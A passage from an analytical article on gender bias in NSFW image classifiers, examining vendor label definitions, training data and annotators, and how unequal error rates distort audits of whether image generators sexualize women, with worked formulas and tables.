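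This makes the six gaps in the study look quite different. A modest difference in where women and men appear or what they wear would be enough to produce the safety checker's ratio of 1.3 on GCC. To explain the gap for LAION's classifier on the same pictures, some feature would have to be at least 28 times as common in pictures of women as in pictures of men, and appear in about 18% or more of the pictures of women. Makeup, dresses and bras might differ that much, but beaches, kitchens and gyms are unlikely to. So LAION's classifier is probably reacting either to women themselves or to things that few men wear, and the photographs' settings can account for only a small part of its gap.

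The study also did not control for age. LAION's classifier flagged 12.3% of the GCC pictures of people who looked 15 to 29, 3.5% of those who looked 30 to 64, and none of the 223 pictures of older people. If the women in GCC are younger than the men, some of the gender gap is due to age. But age can hardly explain most of it, because the rate for women was higher than the rate for any age group. Separate rates for young women and young men would have settled the question, and the labels needed to calculate them already existed. Skin tone can hardly explain most of the gap either, because the classifier flagged 8.4% of pictures of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of pictures of darker-skinned people, both below the rate for women. The study's figures for children should be treated with caution, because its text and table disagree about which classifiers had the highest error rates.

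### Other models reverse the gap on the same pictures

The photographs also don't fully explain the gap, because some models show the opposite bias on the same collection. *Architecture Matters*, a paper by Zawadzka and Głomb for a Polish AI conference in April 2026, compared NSFW classifiers that work by similarity, as the safety checker does, with vision-language models that follow written instructions. It calculated false positive rates for women and men on the PHASE-labelled pictures from GCC. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two others removed pictures of women more often.

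The reversal means that the sex with the higher error rate can depend on the model, even when the pictures are the same. If the women's pictures in GCC were more revealing, and every model responded to that in the same way, every model should have flagged more women.

Two of the models may have flagged more men for reasons other than sex, because they made moderation decisions, and moderation often covers more than sexual content. A model that also removes pictures of weapons, fights or smoking could easily flag more men, because such pictures may show men more often. An audit of sexual content would need the reason for each removal. The newer models make this easier because they gave a written explanation for each decision, so a researcher could discard the removals for violence and recalculate the gap. The explanations would need checking, because a model can produce a plausible reason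 that had little to do with its decision.

Zawadzka and Głomb also found that models designed to reason before they answer did not consistently reduce the bias. Their abstract gives the direction of the gaps but not the rates, so the reversals may be anywhere from a fraction of a point to as large as the gap for LAION's classifier. The direction alone suggests that a researcher who replaces an old classifier with a vision-language model could turn an overcount of women into an overcount of men.

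### A test where everyone is nude

In most photographs, it is hard to separate the effect of gender from the effect of clothing. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) come closer to doing so in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, although they mainly wanted to know how often classifiers confuse artistic nudes with pornography. They used 3,173 artworks tagged "female-nude" or "male-nude" in the online collection WikiArt, with about four times as many female nudes as male ones.

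They tested three public classifiers that label a picture safe or unsafe: NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (the model Yahoo uses) and Private Detector (from the dating app Bumble). They treated every artwork as safe, so each flag counted as a false positive. They also ran the classifiers on 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit to measure the detection rate.

| Classifier | Female nudes in art flagged | Male nudes in art flagged | Pornographic pictures flagged |
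|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |

NudeNet flagged female nudes about 1.5 times as often as male nudes, and Private Detector flagged them 1.7 times as often. Both differences were statistically significant. OpenNSFW2 flagged over a third of each group, with almost no gap between them.

These ratios are much smaller than those for LAION's classifier or the five-category network. One possible reason is that everyone in the artworks is nude, so differences in clothing can't add to the gap. But the classifiers also differ, and most of the pictures are probably paintings, so we can't tell from this comparison how much clothing matters. Artworks with the same tag may also show women more often in sexual poses or from the front, and nobody matched them for pose or angle.

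OpenNSFW2 flagged female and male nudes at nearly the same rate overall, but the gap changed direction between periods. Among works from before 1800, it flagged 50.8% of the female nudes and 42.0% of the male ones. Among works from 1800 to 1850, it flagged 45.5% of the female nudes and 55.7% of the male ones. Only about a fifth of the collection shows men, so some of these groups must be small, and part of the variation is probably chance. Still, an overall gap near zero doesn't guarantee similar rates for both sexes in each type of picture. If a researcher's image generator favors one style, a classifier that looks balanced on average could still flag one sex much more often.

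All three classifiers agreed in flagging 81 of the artworks, and 75 of these showed at least one woman. The collection has four female nudes for every male one, so about 65 would be expected if the classifiers flagged both at the same rate. Eleven of the 81 were by a single painter, Zinaida Serebriakova, who made fewer than 2% of the works in the collection. Amedeo Modigliani had 54 works there to her 53, but only three were among the 81. A few artists with a distinctive style can therefore shift the rates for a whole group. The usual significance tests treat every picture as independent evidence, so they make the gender gaps look somewhat more certain than they are.

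Reading the percentages as false-positive rates also depends on treating artistic nudity as safe, which Riccio and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For an auditor who counts all nudity, artistic or not, they would be detection rates. NudeNet would then be detecting only 8.3% of the nude women and 5.5% of the nude men, and its problem would be missed nudity rather than false positives.

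### What holds across the tests

Leu and colleagues and Riccio and colleagues together report nine comparisons, covering six classifiers. The rate was higher for women in eight and higher for men, by 0.7 points, in the ninth, which tested OpenNSFW2. Two of the eight are so close or so small that a few sexual pictures or a modest difference in settings could account for them. Still, none of the nine shows an older classifier with a clearly higher rate for men. The only clear candidates are the two models in Zawadzka and Głomb's test.

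The size of the gap varies between collections much more than its direction does. At the same threshold, LAION's classifier wrongly flagged 18.5% of women in one collection and 5.1% in the other, while its rate for men barely changed. NudeNet flagged 8.0% of the WikiArt nudes but 34.7% of 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored. A researcher can't use an error rate from one of these tests to correct her own count, because her generated pictures don't closely resemble any of these collections and she may have set a different threshold.

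A classifier can also have few false positives because it flags few images. Private Detector made the fewest mistakes on art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornographic pictures. Riccio and colleagues concluded that it was more permissive toward nudity in general and no better at recognizing art. Lowering its threshold would probably make it flag more pornography and more art, but the effect on the gap between women and men is unknown.

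Of the four teams, only Riccio and colleagues report detection rates, and they give one figure per classifier for all the pornographic pictures, without separating women from men. If NudeNet caught 98% of the sexual pictures of women and 85% of those of men, its overall rate could still be close to 96%, provided the large majority of the pictures showed women. An audit using that classifier would then undercount sexualized men, and a test for false positives would not reveal the problem, however many harmless photographs it included.

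## Is the gap a mistake, or the rule the classifier was taught?

All of these tests count a flag on a non-sexual picture as a mistake. No written rule would explain some of these flags, such as one on a clothed woman eating lunch, but others follow from a rule that the classifier's makers chose. If a vendor defines a bare female chest as explicit and a bare male chest as something milder, a classifier that flags only the woman is working as designed, and any complaint has to be about the rule.

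A gap between women and men can come from the list of labels, the training pictures, the annotators who labelled those pictures, or links that the network learned between feminine features and sexual content. All four can affect the same classifier. Anyone can read the label lists, but outsiders know very little about the annotators.

### Labels that name a sex

Amazon replaced its moderation labels in 2024, and AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* matches the old labels to the new ones. "Exposed Female Nipple" now comes under "Explicit", along with exposed genitalia. "Exposed Male Nipple", which replaced "Barechested Male", comes under a milder heading, "Non-Explicit Nudity of Intimate parts and Kissing". A classifier that applied these labels without error to 100 pictures of topless women and 100 of topless men would label all of the women and none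 of the men as explicit. A researcher who counted the pictures under both headings would find 100 of women and 100 of men.

Hive makes the same distinction. It classes a picture as NSFW if a female nipple is visible, but a shirtless man is only "suggestive". A picture counts as male nudity only if it shows genitals or buttocks. Hive also has classes for female swimwear and female cleavage, but no male equivalents. Both Hive and Sightengine, another moderation vendor, label underwear partly by who is wearing it. Hive's class for panties excludes men who wear them, and Sightengine's guide *Nudity Detection* puts a woman in men's underwear in the lingerie class.

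NudeNet is different because it only reports body parts, and the researcher decides which ones count. notAI-tech's *Lightweight Nudity Detection*, the page for the current software package, lists 18 labels, including one for an exposed female breast and one for an exposed male breast. A researcher who counts only the female label introduces the gendered rule. But the list also has labels for covered female breasts and covered female genitalia, with no male equivalents. An older list from notAI-tech described the genitalia label as "Provocative, but covered". Including these labels can add women in swimsuits to the count, but not men in trunks.

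The gendered labels suit customers whose rules make the same distinction. Meta, for example, bans uncovered female nipples, although Sightengine notes exceptions for some contexts related to breastfeeding, birth, health or protest. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, objected that the policy rests on "a binary view of gender". A more accurate classifier would not resolve that objection, because it would only enforce the same rule more consistently. The rule also requires the software to classify the person's gender. If it relies on the face or hair to do so, feminine features can affect the result even under a rule that mentions only nipples.

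Labels can also contribute to bias even when they are all correct. *Diagnosing Gender Bias In Image Recognition Systems (Research Summary)* (Than, 2021) describes a study by Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues of photographs of members of the US Congress. Human annotators agreed with the labels from Google's software. But pictures of women got three times as many labels for physical traits and body, while pictures of men got about 1.5 times as many for occupation. All these labels could be correct, because every member has both physical traits and an occupation. NudeNet's label for covered breasts could produce the same kind of imbalance even if it were always applied correctly.

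### Where the training pictures came from

Many people suspect that the gap comes from the training pictures, because women appear in so much of the pornography on the web. The available documents make this plausible but don't include the numbers needed to check it.

The best-documented source is *NSFW Data Scraper*, data scientist Alexander Kim's (alex000kim) set of scripts for collecting pictures. Kim warns that the resulting dataset is noisy and calls its five categories "loosely defined". The five-category network uses the same categories, so it probably learned from this collection or one like it. The collection had over 220,000 images when Synced (2019), an AI news site, reported on it in January 2019, and the examples for "sexy" were nude photos, Playboy, bikinis and beach volleyball. Kim's description no longer mentions volleyball. The following month, Synced (2019) described a larger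 collection with almost 1.6 million links, whose makers warned that some sources mixed NSFW and neutral pictures.

The references to Playboy and bikinis suggest that the "sexy" category contains mostly images of women, but Kim gives no breakdown by gender. If images of volleyball players stayed in that category, a network trained on it could be correctly reproducing its training labels when classifying a woman playing volleyball as "sexy".

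If most of the pornography in a training set shows women, that creates a gap only if the neutral pictures have a different gender mix. Suppose a training set has 1,000 sexual pictures, 900 of women and 100 of men, and 1,000 neutral ones, 500 of each. Then 64% of the pictures of women are sexual, compared with 17% of those of men. The network will make fewer mistakes in training if it leans toward "sexual" when an ambiguous picture shows a woman. Now suppose that 900 of the neutral pictures also show women. Half the pictures of each sex are then sexual, and gender alone doesn't help the network tell sexual pictures from neutral ones. A developer could therefore reduce the problem by adding neutral pictures of women, without finding more pornography with men.

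Riccio and colleagues did retrain their three classifiers on the same new pictures, although for another purpose, with WikiArt nudes as safe and pornography from Reddit as unsafe. Before retraining, the classifiers rated between 52% and 79% of the 143 contemporary artworks that platforms had censored as safe. Afterwards, they rated between 58% and 64% as safe. Since their rates became more similar, much of their earlier disagreement probably came from their training data. Riccio and colleagues did not report separate rates for women and men after retraining, so we don't know whether the gender gap changed.

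### Who labelled them

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested to the Guardian that straight men had probably labelled the training photographs. They might see a man working out as fitness and a woman working out as racy. The labellers may also have come from a more conservative culture than the people in the US and Europe who see the results, according to the article. Both explanations are conjectures, and the article gives no evidence about who the labellers were.

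Mitchell's explanation also fits some classifiers better than others. Kim's scripts collect pictures mostly from Reddit forums, so the people who posted there did much of the sorting. According to Riccio and colleagues, NudeNet's makers first trained it on 160,000 pictures that Yahoo's classifier had labelled, and then on a private collection. Anyone who applies Hive's definitions will mark a topless woman as NSFW and a topless man as suggestive, whatever their own sexuality. Annotators' personal views matter most when the instructions are vague, as with Microsoft's definition of "racy".

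Researchers could easily test this idea by giving the same matched pairs and the same written definition to straight men, straight women, gay men and lesbians in several countries. If only the straight men rated the women as racier, Mitchell's explanation would look much stronger. If every group did so by about the same amount, the cause would have to be something they shared, such as a common norm about women's bodies.

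### When a flag breaks the classifier's own definition

Biased labels and unbalanced training pictures can lead a network to treat feminine features as signs of sexual content. The heat maps that centered on women's faces and the high score for a man holding a bra suggest that this happens. Researchers have also looked for this link in CLIP.

This source produces the clearest mistakes. A "porn" flag on a clothed woman eating is an error whatever a society thinks about women's chests, because the makers of the five-category network could not plausibly have intended a definition of pornography that covers such an image.

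A gap can come partly from mistakes and partly from the rule. Suppose a classifier is given equal numbers of pictures of women and men, and flags 50 more of the women. In 30 of those 50, the woman is topless and the classifier's written rule covers female nipples. In the other 20, she is fully dressed. Better training could remove the 20, but the 30 will remain until somebody changes the rule.

### Five pictures and four concepts

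People often use a single score as evidence for four different things. Nudity is about which body parts are bare. Raciness is how sexually suggestive a picture is. Sexualization means presenting someone sexually when the subject doesn't call for it, as when a request for a picture of a lawyer produces a woman in lingerie. Objectification means presenting a person as a thing to look at or use, and a picture can do this to a fully dressed woman by showing her body without her head.

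| Picture | Nudity | Raciness | Sexualization | Objectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare-chested man at a pool | Not for Hive; non-explicit for Amazon | "Suggestive" for Hive | No, but an office portrait would be different | Only if the framing reduces him to a torso |
| Bare-chested woman at a pool | Yes for both vendors | Both rate her above their milder category | Same as for the man | Same as for the man |
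| Woman breastfeeding | Yes for both vendors if a nipple shows | Viewers disagree | No | No |
| Clinical breast examination | Yes for both vendors if a nipple shows | Not on an ordinary reading | No | No, even if a close-up leaves out her face |
| Woman in a sports bra at a gym | No | "Suggestive" for Hive | No | Only if the camera singles out her chest |

A classifier could flag all five of these pictures even if none of them sexualizes or objectifies anyone. The tools the Guardian tested scored images for nudity and sexual content, though its headline said that algorithms "objectify women's bodies". Those scores may show that the software treats women unfairly, but that wouldn't show that the pictures objectify them.

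Whether a flag is a mistake can also depend on the vendor's definitions. The breast examination fits Amazon's label for nudity but not Microsoft's for sexual content. Hive's definition of NSFW includes female nipples and lists no exception for breastfeeding. Meta's policy does make that exception, so a platform that used Hive's classifier to enforce a policy like Meta's would need another step to recognize breastfeeding.

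Even within Hive's own definitions, a sports bra counts as female underwear but is excluded from the "bra" class. The broader "suggestive" class also includes pictures that score highly for female underwear, so a picture of a woman dressed for the gym can be classed as suggestive. Pictures of shirtless men, who are showing more skin, are also in that class.

The earliest nudity detectors did not use gendered labels. They measured how much of a picture was skin-colored, a rule that would usually give the shirtless man a higher score than the woman in the sports bra. But this was still a poor measure of sexual content. Riccio and colleagues note that these detectors could misclassify people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies, and that their results depended on lighting and skin color.

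Some of what makes a picture sexual isn't visible in it. Riccio and colleagues cite an Oxford dictionary definition in which pornography is defined partly by its maker's intention to arouse. The same nude photograph could appear in a medical textbook or on a pornographic website, and a classifier that receives only the pixels would have to give it the same score in both places.

### Should comparable photographs get the same score?

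The argument that a higher score for women is bias usually runs like this:

1. The photographs of the woman and the man are comparable.
2. The score measures the same concept in both.
3. The scores should therefore match, and a classifier that scores the woman higher is biased.

The size of the gap can depend on which pictures of men and women we treat as comparable. If we match them by the amount of bare skin, a shirtless man goes with a topless woman. If we match them by garment, the man has to wear a bra, which is unusual. If we match them by what people ordinarily wear for an activity, a shirtless man at the gym goes with a woman in a sports bra. Carolina Are, a researcher and pole-dance instructor, made this last kind of comparison in 2019, when she told the Guardian that her tame workout pictures did not appear under #FemaleFitness on Instagram, while #MaleFitness was full of oiled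 men.

The second premise is false for nudity as Amazon and Hive define it, because their definitions differ by sex. It seems more plausible for raciness, since Google and Microsoft use the same definition for everyone. But the conclusion follows only if we also assume that two pictures with the same pose, clothing, setting and framing are equally racy.

A defender of the classifier can argue that the gap is not a mistake. "Suggestive" describes how viewers take a picture, and viewers in a given society may well find a woman's picture more suggestive than a matching picture of a man. If they do, a classifier that predicts their reactions should give the woman's picture a higher score. This defense works only for raciness, since viewers' reactions can't make a picture of a woman eating pornographic. It also needs evidence, such as ratings of matched pairs by a sample of people from that society.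 A vendor can't assume that its customers' users see women's bodies as its annotators did.

Abeba Birhane, a specialist in large image datasets, told the Guardian that recognizing raciness is not like recognizing a table. "You cannot have one single uncontested definition of raciness," she said. This means critics can't assume that the correct scores for men and women are equal, and vendors can't call their scores accurate unless they say whose judgment the scores predict. A service that sells one raciness score to customers around the world has to choose one audience's judgment or blend several.

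Suppose, though, that the defender is right about one society. Viewers there call 30% of gym pictures of women racy and 10% of otherwise identical pictures of men, and a classifier reproduces their judgments perfectly. A researcher uses it to test an image generator that dresses and poses women and men alike. The classifier labels 30% of the pictures of women racy and 10% of the pictures of men, so she concludes that the generator sexualizes women three times as often as men. Her conclusion is wrong, even though the classifier made no errors by the viewers' standard. The threefold gap comes from the viewers' judgments, and she would have found it with any generator that treated women and men the same.

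This seems a decisive objection to using such a classifier to find out whether a generator reproduces its society's view of women. The classifier would still suit a study of how people are likely to react to the pictures, and it might help a platform predict complaints. Mitchell objects to that last use on moral grounds, because if platforms act on these reactions, they reinforce the idea that women must cover themselves more than men.

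### Nude men cut off at the waist

A definition based on body parts can also leave male nudity out of a count. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten popular Stable Diffusion models with ten NSFW prompts for men and ten for women. Each model made 20 pictures per prompt, which gave 2,000 pictures per sex. In 54.15% of the male pictures, the frame ended at the waist and left out the genitals. The genitals were covered or out of frame in only 18.4% of the female pictures.

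Schneider and Hagendorff classified the pictures with Hive, using a threshold of 0.7 for its NSFW class. Under Hive's definitions, a nude man shown only from the waist up counts as shirtless, and therefore as suggestive, while a nude woman in the same frame counts as NSFW because her nipples are visible. Two prompts can therefore ask for the same thing and produce pictures with the same framing, but only the picture of the woman will be counted as NSFW.

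The size of the gap depends heavily on the rule. If only visible genitals count, about 82% of the women's pictures qualify and at most 46% of the men's. Under Hive's rule, the men's figure can't rise much above 46%, but the women's can go higher because bare breasts also count. If a bare chest counts for both sexes, the men's figure could be as high as the women's. The genitals-only rule applies the same standard to both sexes, so the gap under that rule is evidence that the models frame nude men and women differently.

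The study's averages for Hive's flags are 0.306 for the male prompts and 0.694 for the female ones. These add up to exactly 1, so they may be each sex's share of the flagged pictures rather than flag rates. A flag rate of 69% would also be surprisingly low if 82% of the women's pictures showed genitals. Either way, Hive flagged the women's pictures about 2.3 times as often as the men's, and part of that difference comes from Hive's definition of what it flags.

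The 54% of nude men that Hive didn't flag may not all be mistakes, because a picture that ends at the waist can't show whether the man is wearing trousers, and many people would not call a bare-chested man nude. An auditor testing whether the models obey requests for nudity might count him anyway, while one measuring how explicit the results are might not. Reporting bare chests and visible genitals separately for each sex would serve both auditors.

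Schneider and Hagendorff report that the models also gave men female genitals in 12% of images. Hive's class for female nudity includes female genitalia, so an audit that took each person's gender from the nudity labels could count these men as women. Schneider and Hagendorff infer that the models' training data contained more female than male nudity. If the training data for NSFW classifiers has the same imbalance, the classifiers may also be worse at recognizing nude men when the whole body is in the frame.

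## How do unequal error rates distort a count of sexual images by gender?

Whatever definition of "sexual" an auditor chooses, the flagged pictures come from two sources. Some are sexual pictures that the classifier caught, and the rest are non-sexual pictures that it flagged by mistake. If p is the true rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the observed rate q is

q = d × p + f × (1 − p).

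Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to relate positive tests to actual infections. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it from basic probability and applies it separately to each group in a comparison. For women and men, the formula involves two true rates, two detection rates and two false positive rates, but the auditor sees only the two observed rates they produce.

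The formula can also be written as q = f + (d − f) × p. If the classifier flags sexual pictures more often than harmless ones, the observed rate can't fall below f, even when none of the pictures are sexual.

### A generator that treats both sexes alike

Suppose that 5% of a generator's pictures of women are sexual, and the same share of its pictures of men. The researcher from the first example makes 1,000 pictures of each sex and runs LAION's classifier over them. Assume that it catches 90% of the sexual pictures of either sex, and that its false positive rates are those Leu and colleagues found on the GCC photographs, 18.53% for women and 0.66% for men.

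Of the 1,000 pictures of women, 50 are sexual, and the classifier flags 45 of them. It also flags about 176 of the 950 harmless ones. For men, it also flags 45 sexual pictures, but only about 6 harmless ones. She reports 22.1% for women and 5.1% for men, and concludes that the generator sexualizes women more than four times as often. But about four in five of the flagged pictures of women are harmless, compared with about one in eight of the flagged pictures of men.

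The false positive rates from COCO, 5.123% and 0.798%, give a smaller gap. The size of the distortion also depends on how many pictures are actually sexual.

| True rate for both sexes | Women, GCC errors | Men, GCC errors | Ratio | Women, COCO errors | Men, COCO errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.2% | 1.6% | 12.4 | 6.0% | 1.7% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 22.1% | 5.1% | 4.3 | 9.4% | 5.3% | 1.8 |
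| 40% | 47.1% | 36.4% | 1.3 | 39.1% | 36.5% | 1.1 |

The false gap between women and men is largest when sexual pictures are rare, because there are more harmless pictures to misclassify. If the true share of sexual pictures (p) and the detection rate are the same for both genders, the gap in percentage points is (f for women − f for men) × (1 − p), where f is the false positive rate. The ratio of the share flagged for women to the share flagged for men changes even more. If no pictures were sexual, it would equal the ratio of the false positive rates, which is 28 for GCC and 6.4 for COCO.

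Studies of whether a generator sexualizes women unasked need innocuous prompts, such as "a photo of a lawyer", and false positives matter most for those prompts. The same problem occurs in medicine. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The test's estimated false positive rate was only about 3%, but HIV was rare enough that they estimated the true rate at 2.4%.

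### When the classifier misses more men

The 90% detection rate is an assumption, and it looks too high for some classifiers. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), a study of methods for making a generator "forget" a concept such as nudity, tested NudeNet on nude pictures chosen to be easy to recognize. In that test, NudeNet detected at least one exposed body part in 73% of the AI-generated pictures, and in 68% and 58% of the pictures from two other sources. But Riccio and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged 95.8% of pornographic pictures from Reddit, so detection seems to vary a lot with the material.

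The unlearning study also gives lower miss rates, between 12% and 25%, but these appear to be shares of all 1,800 checks, six body parts in each of 300 pictures. Many of those checks must have been for parts that the picture didn't show, such as male genitals in a picture of a woman, so NudeNet would have missed a higher share of the parts that were visible.

Neither study gives separate detection rates for women and men. One reason to expect a lower rate for men is that image generators tend to cut nude men off at the waist. Suppose a classifier has the COCO false positive rates and catches 90% of the sexual pictures of each sex, and then its detection rate for men drops to 60%. If 5% of the pictures of each sex are sexual, the men's observed rate falls from 5.3% to 3.8%, and the ratio of women to men rises from 1.8 to 2.5. If 40% are sexual, the men's observed rate falls from 36.5% to 24.5%,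 while the women's stays at 39.1%.

When the true rates are equal, the two kinds of error add up:

gap = (d for women − d for men) × p + (f for women − f for men) × (1 − p).

When 5% of images are truly sexual, the classifier's lower detection rate for men accounts for 1.5 points of the 5.6-point gap between women and men, and false positives account for the rest. When 40% are, the lower detection rate accounts for 12 of 14.6 points. False positives are therefore the main concern for a researcher who uses innocuous prompts, while missed sexual images of men matter more if the prompts ask for nudity.

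### Errors that hide or reverse a real difference

Besides creating or widening a gap, the errors can hide or reverse one. Suppose again that the GCC error rates apply, with 90% detection, and that 5% of the pictures of women and 24% of those of men are sexual. The researcher would get 22.1% for both and report that the generator treats them equally. If the men's true rate were 15%, three times the women's, she would get 22.1% for women and 14.1% for men, and wrongly conclude that the generator sexualizes women more often.

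A classifier that is stricter with men can hide the fact that an image generator sexualizes women more. Zawadzka and Głomb found two vision-language models that are stricter in this way. In a made-up example, suppose such a model wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures of women and 10% of harmless pictures of men, and catches 90% of sexual pictures of either sex. Suppose also that 10% of a generator's pictures of women are sexual, and 2% of its pictures of men. The model would then flag 10.8% of the pictures of women and 11.6% of the pictures of men, even though the generator sexualizes women five times as often.

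Even when error rates are the same for both genders, they can hide a real difference. They shrink the gap to (d − f) times its true size, where d is the share of sexual images flagged and f is the share of other images flagged. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 95% of pornographic pictures and about 35% of artistic nudes of either sex. If 10% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men were pornographic and the rest were artistic nudes, it would flag about 41% and 36%, so a fivefold difference would appear as a ratio of about 1.1. Equal error rates can't reverse which gender has the higher share unless the classifier is worse than chance.

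Classification errors related to a variable under study can push results in any direction, as TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) show in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. They call the belief that such errors only weaken a finding a widespread misconception. Their example is a classifier that labels online comments as toxic with 92% accuracy, but is more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic when it discloses the writer's race or ethnicity. They found a small negative effect of likes on toxicity using the classifier's labels for 448,000 comments, but no detectable effect using human labels for the same comments. They also reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers, and only one reported correcting for classification errors.

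If the classifier detects 90% of sexual pictures, the researcher's original result of 18% for women and 6% for men has two opposite explanations. In the first, the generator is unbiased and 5% of its pictures of each sex are sexual, but the classifier wrongly flags 14.2% of non-sexual pictures of women and 1.6% of those of men. In the second, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of non-sexual pictures of either sex, but 19.1% of the generator's pictures of women and 5.6% of its pictures of men are sexual. A larger sample would only make the observed rates more precise, so it would not help her choose between the two explanations.

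### Comparing a generator before and after a change

Some studies avoid comparing women with men directly. They measure a generator, change it in some way, and measure it again. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, the false positives partly cancel:

q after − q before = (d − f) × (p after − p before).

As long as d is greater than f, a fall in the observed rate then means a real fall in sexual pictures, but the size of the observed fall is less reliable. With the GCC error rates, d − f is about 0.71 for women and 0.89 for men, so the same real fall looks smaller for women.

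| | True rate, both sexes | Observed, women | Observed, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 40% | 47.1% | 36.4% |
| After the change | 10% | 25.7% | 9.6% |
| Fall in percentage points | 30 | 21.4 | 26.8 |
| Fall relative to the starting rate | 75% | 46% | 74% |

A developer who saw only the observed rates might conclude that the change had worked much better for men. The relative fall is especially misleading because false positives for women both raise their starting rate and shrink the measured drop. Even if the change removed every sexual picture, the classifier would still flag 18.5% of the pictures of women. A low detection rate for men would instead shrink the men's measured fall. If the classifier caught only 60% of the sexual pictures of men, that fall would be 17.8 points, smaller than the women's.

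*ScaleErasure* (2026) compares methods for removing nudity from an image generator by counting NudeNet's labels on pictures made from I2P, a standard set of prompts that often lead to inappropriate images. With the paper's own method, the count for female breasts fell 88%, from 283 to 33, and the count for male breasts fell 96%, from 28 to 1. Labeling mistakes could explain why the method seems to have worked slightly less well for women. If 25 of the 283 female labels were mistakes and the same number of mistakes remained afterwards, the real fall was 97%, from 258 to 8. The male counts are also so small that a few labels would change the percentage noticeably.

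With UCE, a rival method, the number of labels for female breasts rose from 283 to 303, while the number for male breasts fell from 28 to 13. Stable error rates alone couldn't explain changes in opposite directions. But these counts don't adjust for how many women and men were drawn, so the edited generator may have drawn more women and fewer men.

### When the error rates don't stay the same

The before-and-after formula depends on the classifier making mistakes at the same rate both times. The correction for imperfect tests in *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, is likewise unbiased only if the test's characteristics stay constant. That condition is harder to meet with an image generator, because any edit changes the pictures the classifier judges.

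For example, an edit might give women's faces less makeup or make them look older. LAION's classifier seems to react strongly to women's faces, so its false positive rate for women might fall from the GCC level to the COCO level. If 5% of the pictures of women were sexual both before and after the edit, the observed rate would still drop from 22.1% to 9.4%, and the developer would wrongly claim to have more than halved the sexualization of women.

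An edit that reduces the number of sexual images can also raise the false positive rate. If it replaces nude women with women in swimsuits, fewer pictures are sexual (under a definition that excludes swimwear), but many of the harmless ones are now borderline. Suppose the true rate falls from 40% to 10% while the false positive rate rises from 18.5% to 30%. The observed rate falls from 47.1% to 36%, so a 30-point improvement looks like an 11-point one.

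Changes in framing mostly affect detection. If an edited generator crops nude men more tightly, a classifier that looks for genitals will miss more of them. In the COCO example, a fall in detection from 90% to 60% would reduce the men's observed rate from 36.5% to 24.5%, even if the number of nude men stayed the same. An auditor who counts only visible genitals would call this a real reduction, so an audit has to define what it is counting before it compares rates.

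Some edits to image generators remove the person altogether. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* used an object detector to check for people in pictures from ten edited generators. With one method, Receler, as many as 38.58% of the pictures had no person in them. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures from prompts for women, and 400 are sexual. After an edit, 386 pictures contain no one, and about 246 (40%) of the other 614 are sexual. Dividing by 1,000 gives a fall from 40% to 24.6%, although the women who remain are sexualized as often as before. Dividing by the number of pictures with people would avoid this mistake, but the researcher should also report how many pictures have no one in them.

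### Averaging scores

Instead of counting flags, some researchers average the classifier's scores. This avoids the choice of a threshold, but it doesn't remove the errors. A group's average score is

p × (average score of its sexual pictures) + (1 − p) × (average score of its non-sexual pictures).

The two averages replace the detection rate and the false positive rate. If harmless pictures of women score higher than harmless pictures of men, the women's average will be higher even if none of these pictures scores high enough to be flagged.

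A classifier can give pictures of women a higher average score than pictures of men and still flag more pictures of men. Suppose that 100 pictures of women all score 0.30, while 20 of 100 pictures of men score 0.95 and the other 80 score 0.05. The average is 0.30 for women and 0.23 for men. At a threshold of 0.7, however, the classifier flags 20 pictures of men and no pictures of women, because the count includes only pictures that score above the threshold.

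With real classifiers, the choice between averaging scores and counting flagged pictures can at least change the size of a difference. On the harmless photographs that Leu and colleagues used, the average score from LAION's classifier was 0.106 for GCC and 0.045 for COCO, a ratio of 2.4. The classifier flagged 7.5% of the GCC pictures and 2.1% of the COCO pictures, a ratio of 3.5.

In *Large image datasets* (2020), Birhane and Prabhu added up each picture's scores for "porn", "sexy" and "hentai" from a five-category network, and averaged the totals for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They plotted these averages against the average gender and age that another model had estimated for each class. The classes with the highest scores contained mostly young women, and the class for bikinis averaged 0.859. Birhane and Prabhu used the scores to find pictures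 to check by hand, which is sensible. The averages would be a much weaker measure of how sexual the classes were, because a classifier that gives women higher scores would produce some of the same pattern.

### Guessing who is in the picture

A prompt such as "a lawyer" doesn't specify gender, so an auditor has to label each picture as showing a woman or a man before calculating separate rates. Many audits use a second model for this. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such tools with human labels on 6,000 generated pictures. All seven were more accurate for men. FairFace, one of the better tools, correctly labelled 98.69% of men and 88.26% of women. A version of CLIP designed to leave out uncertain cases correctly labelled only 37.38% of women.

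Gender classification mistakes move pictures from one group to the other. In the GCC example with a true rate of 5%, the NSFW classifier flags 221 of 1,000 pictures of women and 51 of 1,000 pictures of men. With FairFace's accuracy, about 117 of the women are labeled as men and 13 of the men as women. If these mistakes are unrelated to whether a picture is flagged, they bring the observed rates closer together, to 21.9% for women and 6.9% for men, and the ratio falls from 4.3 to 3.2.

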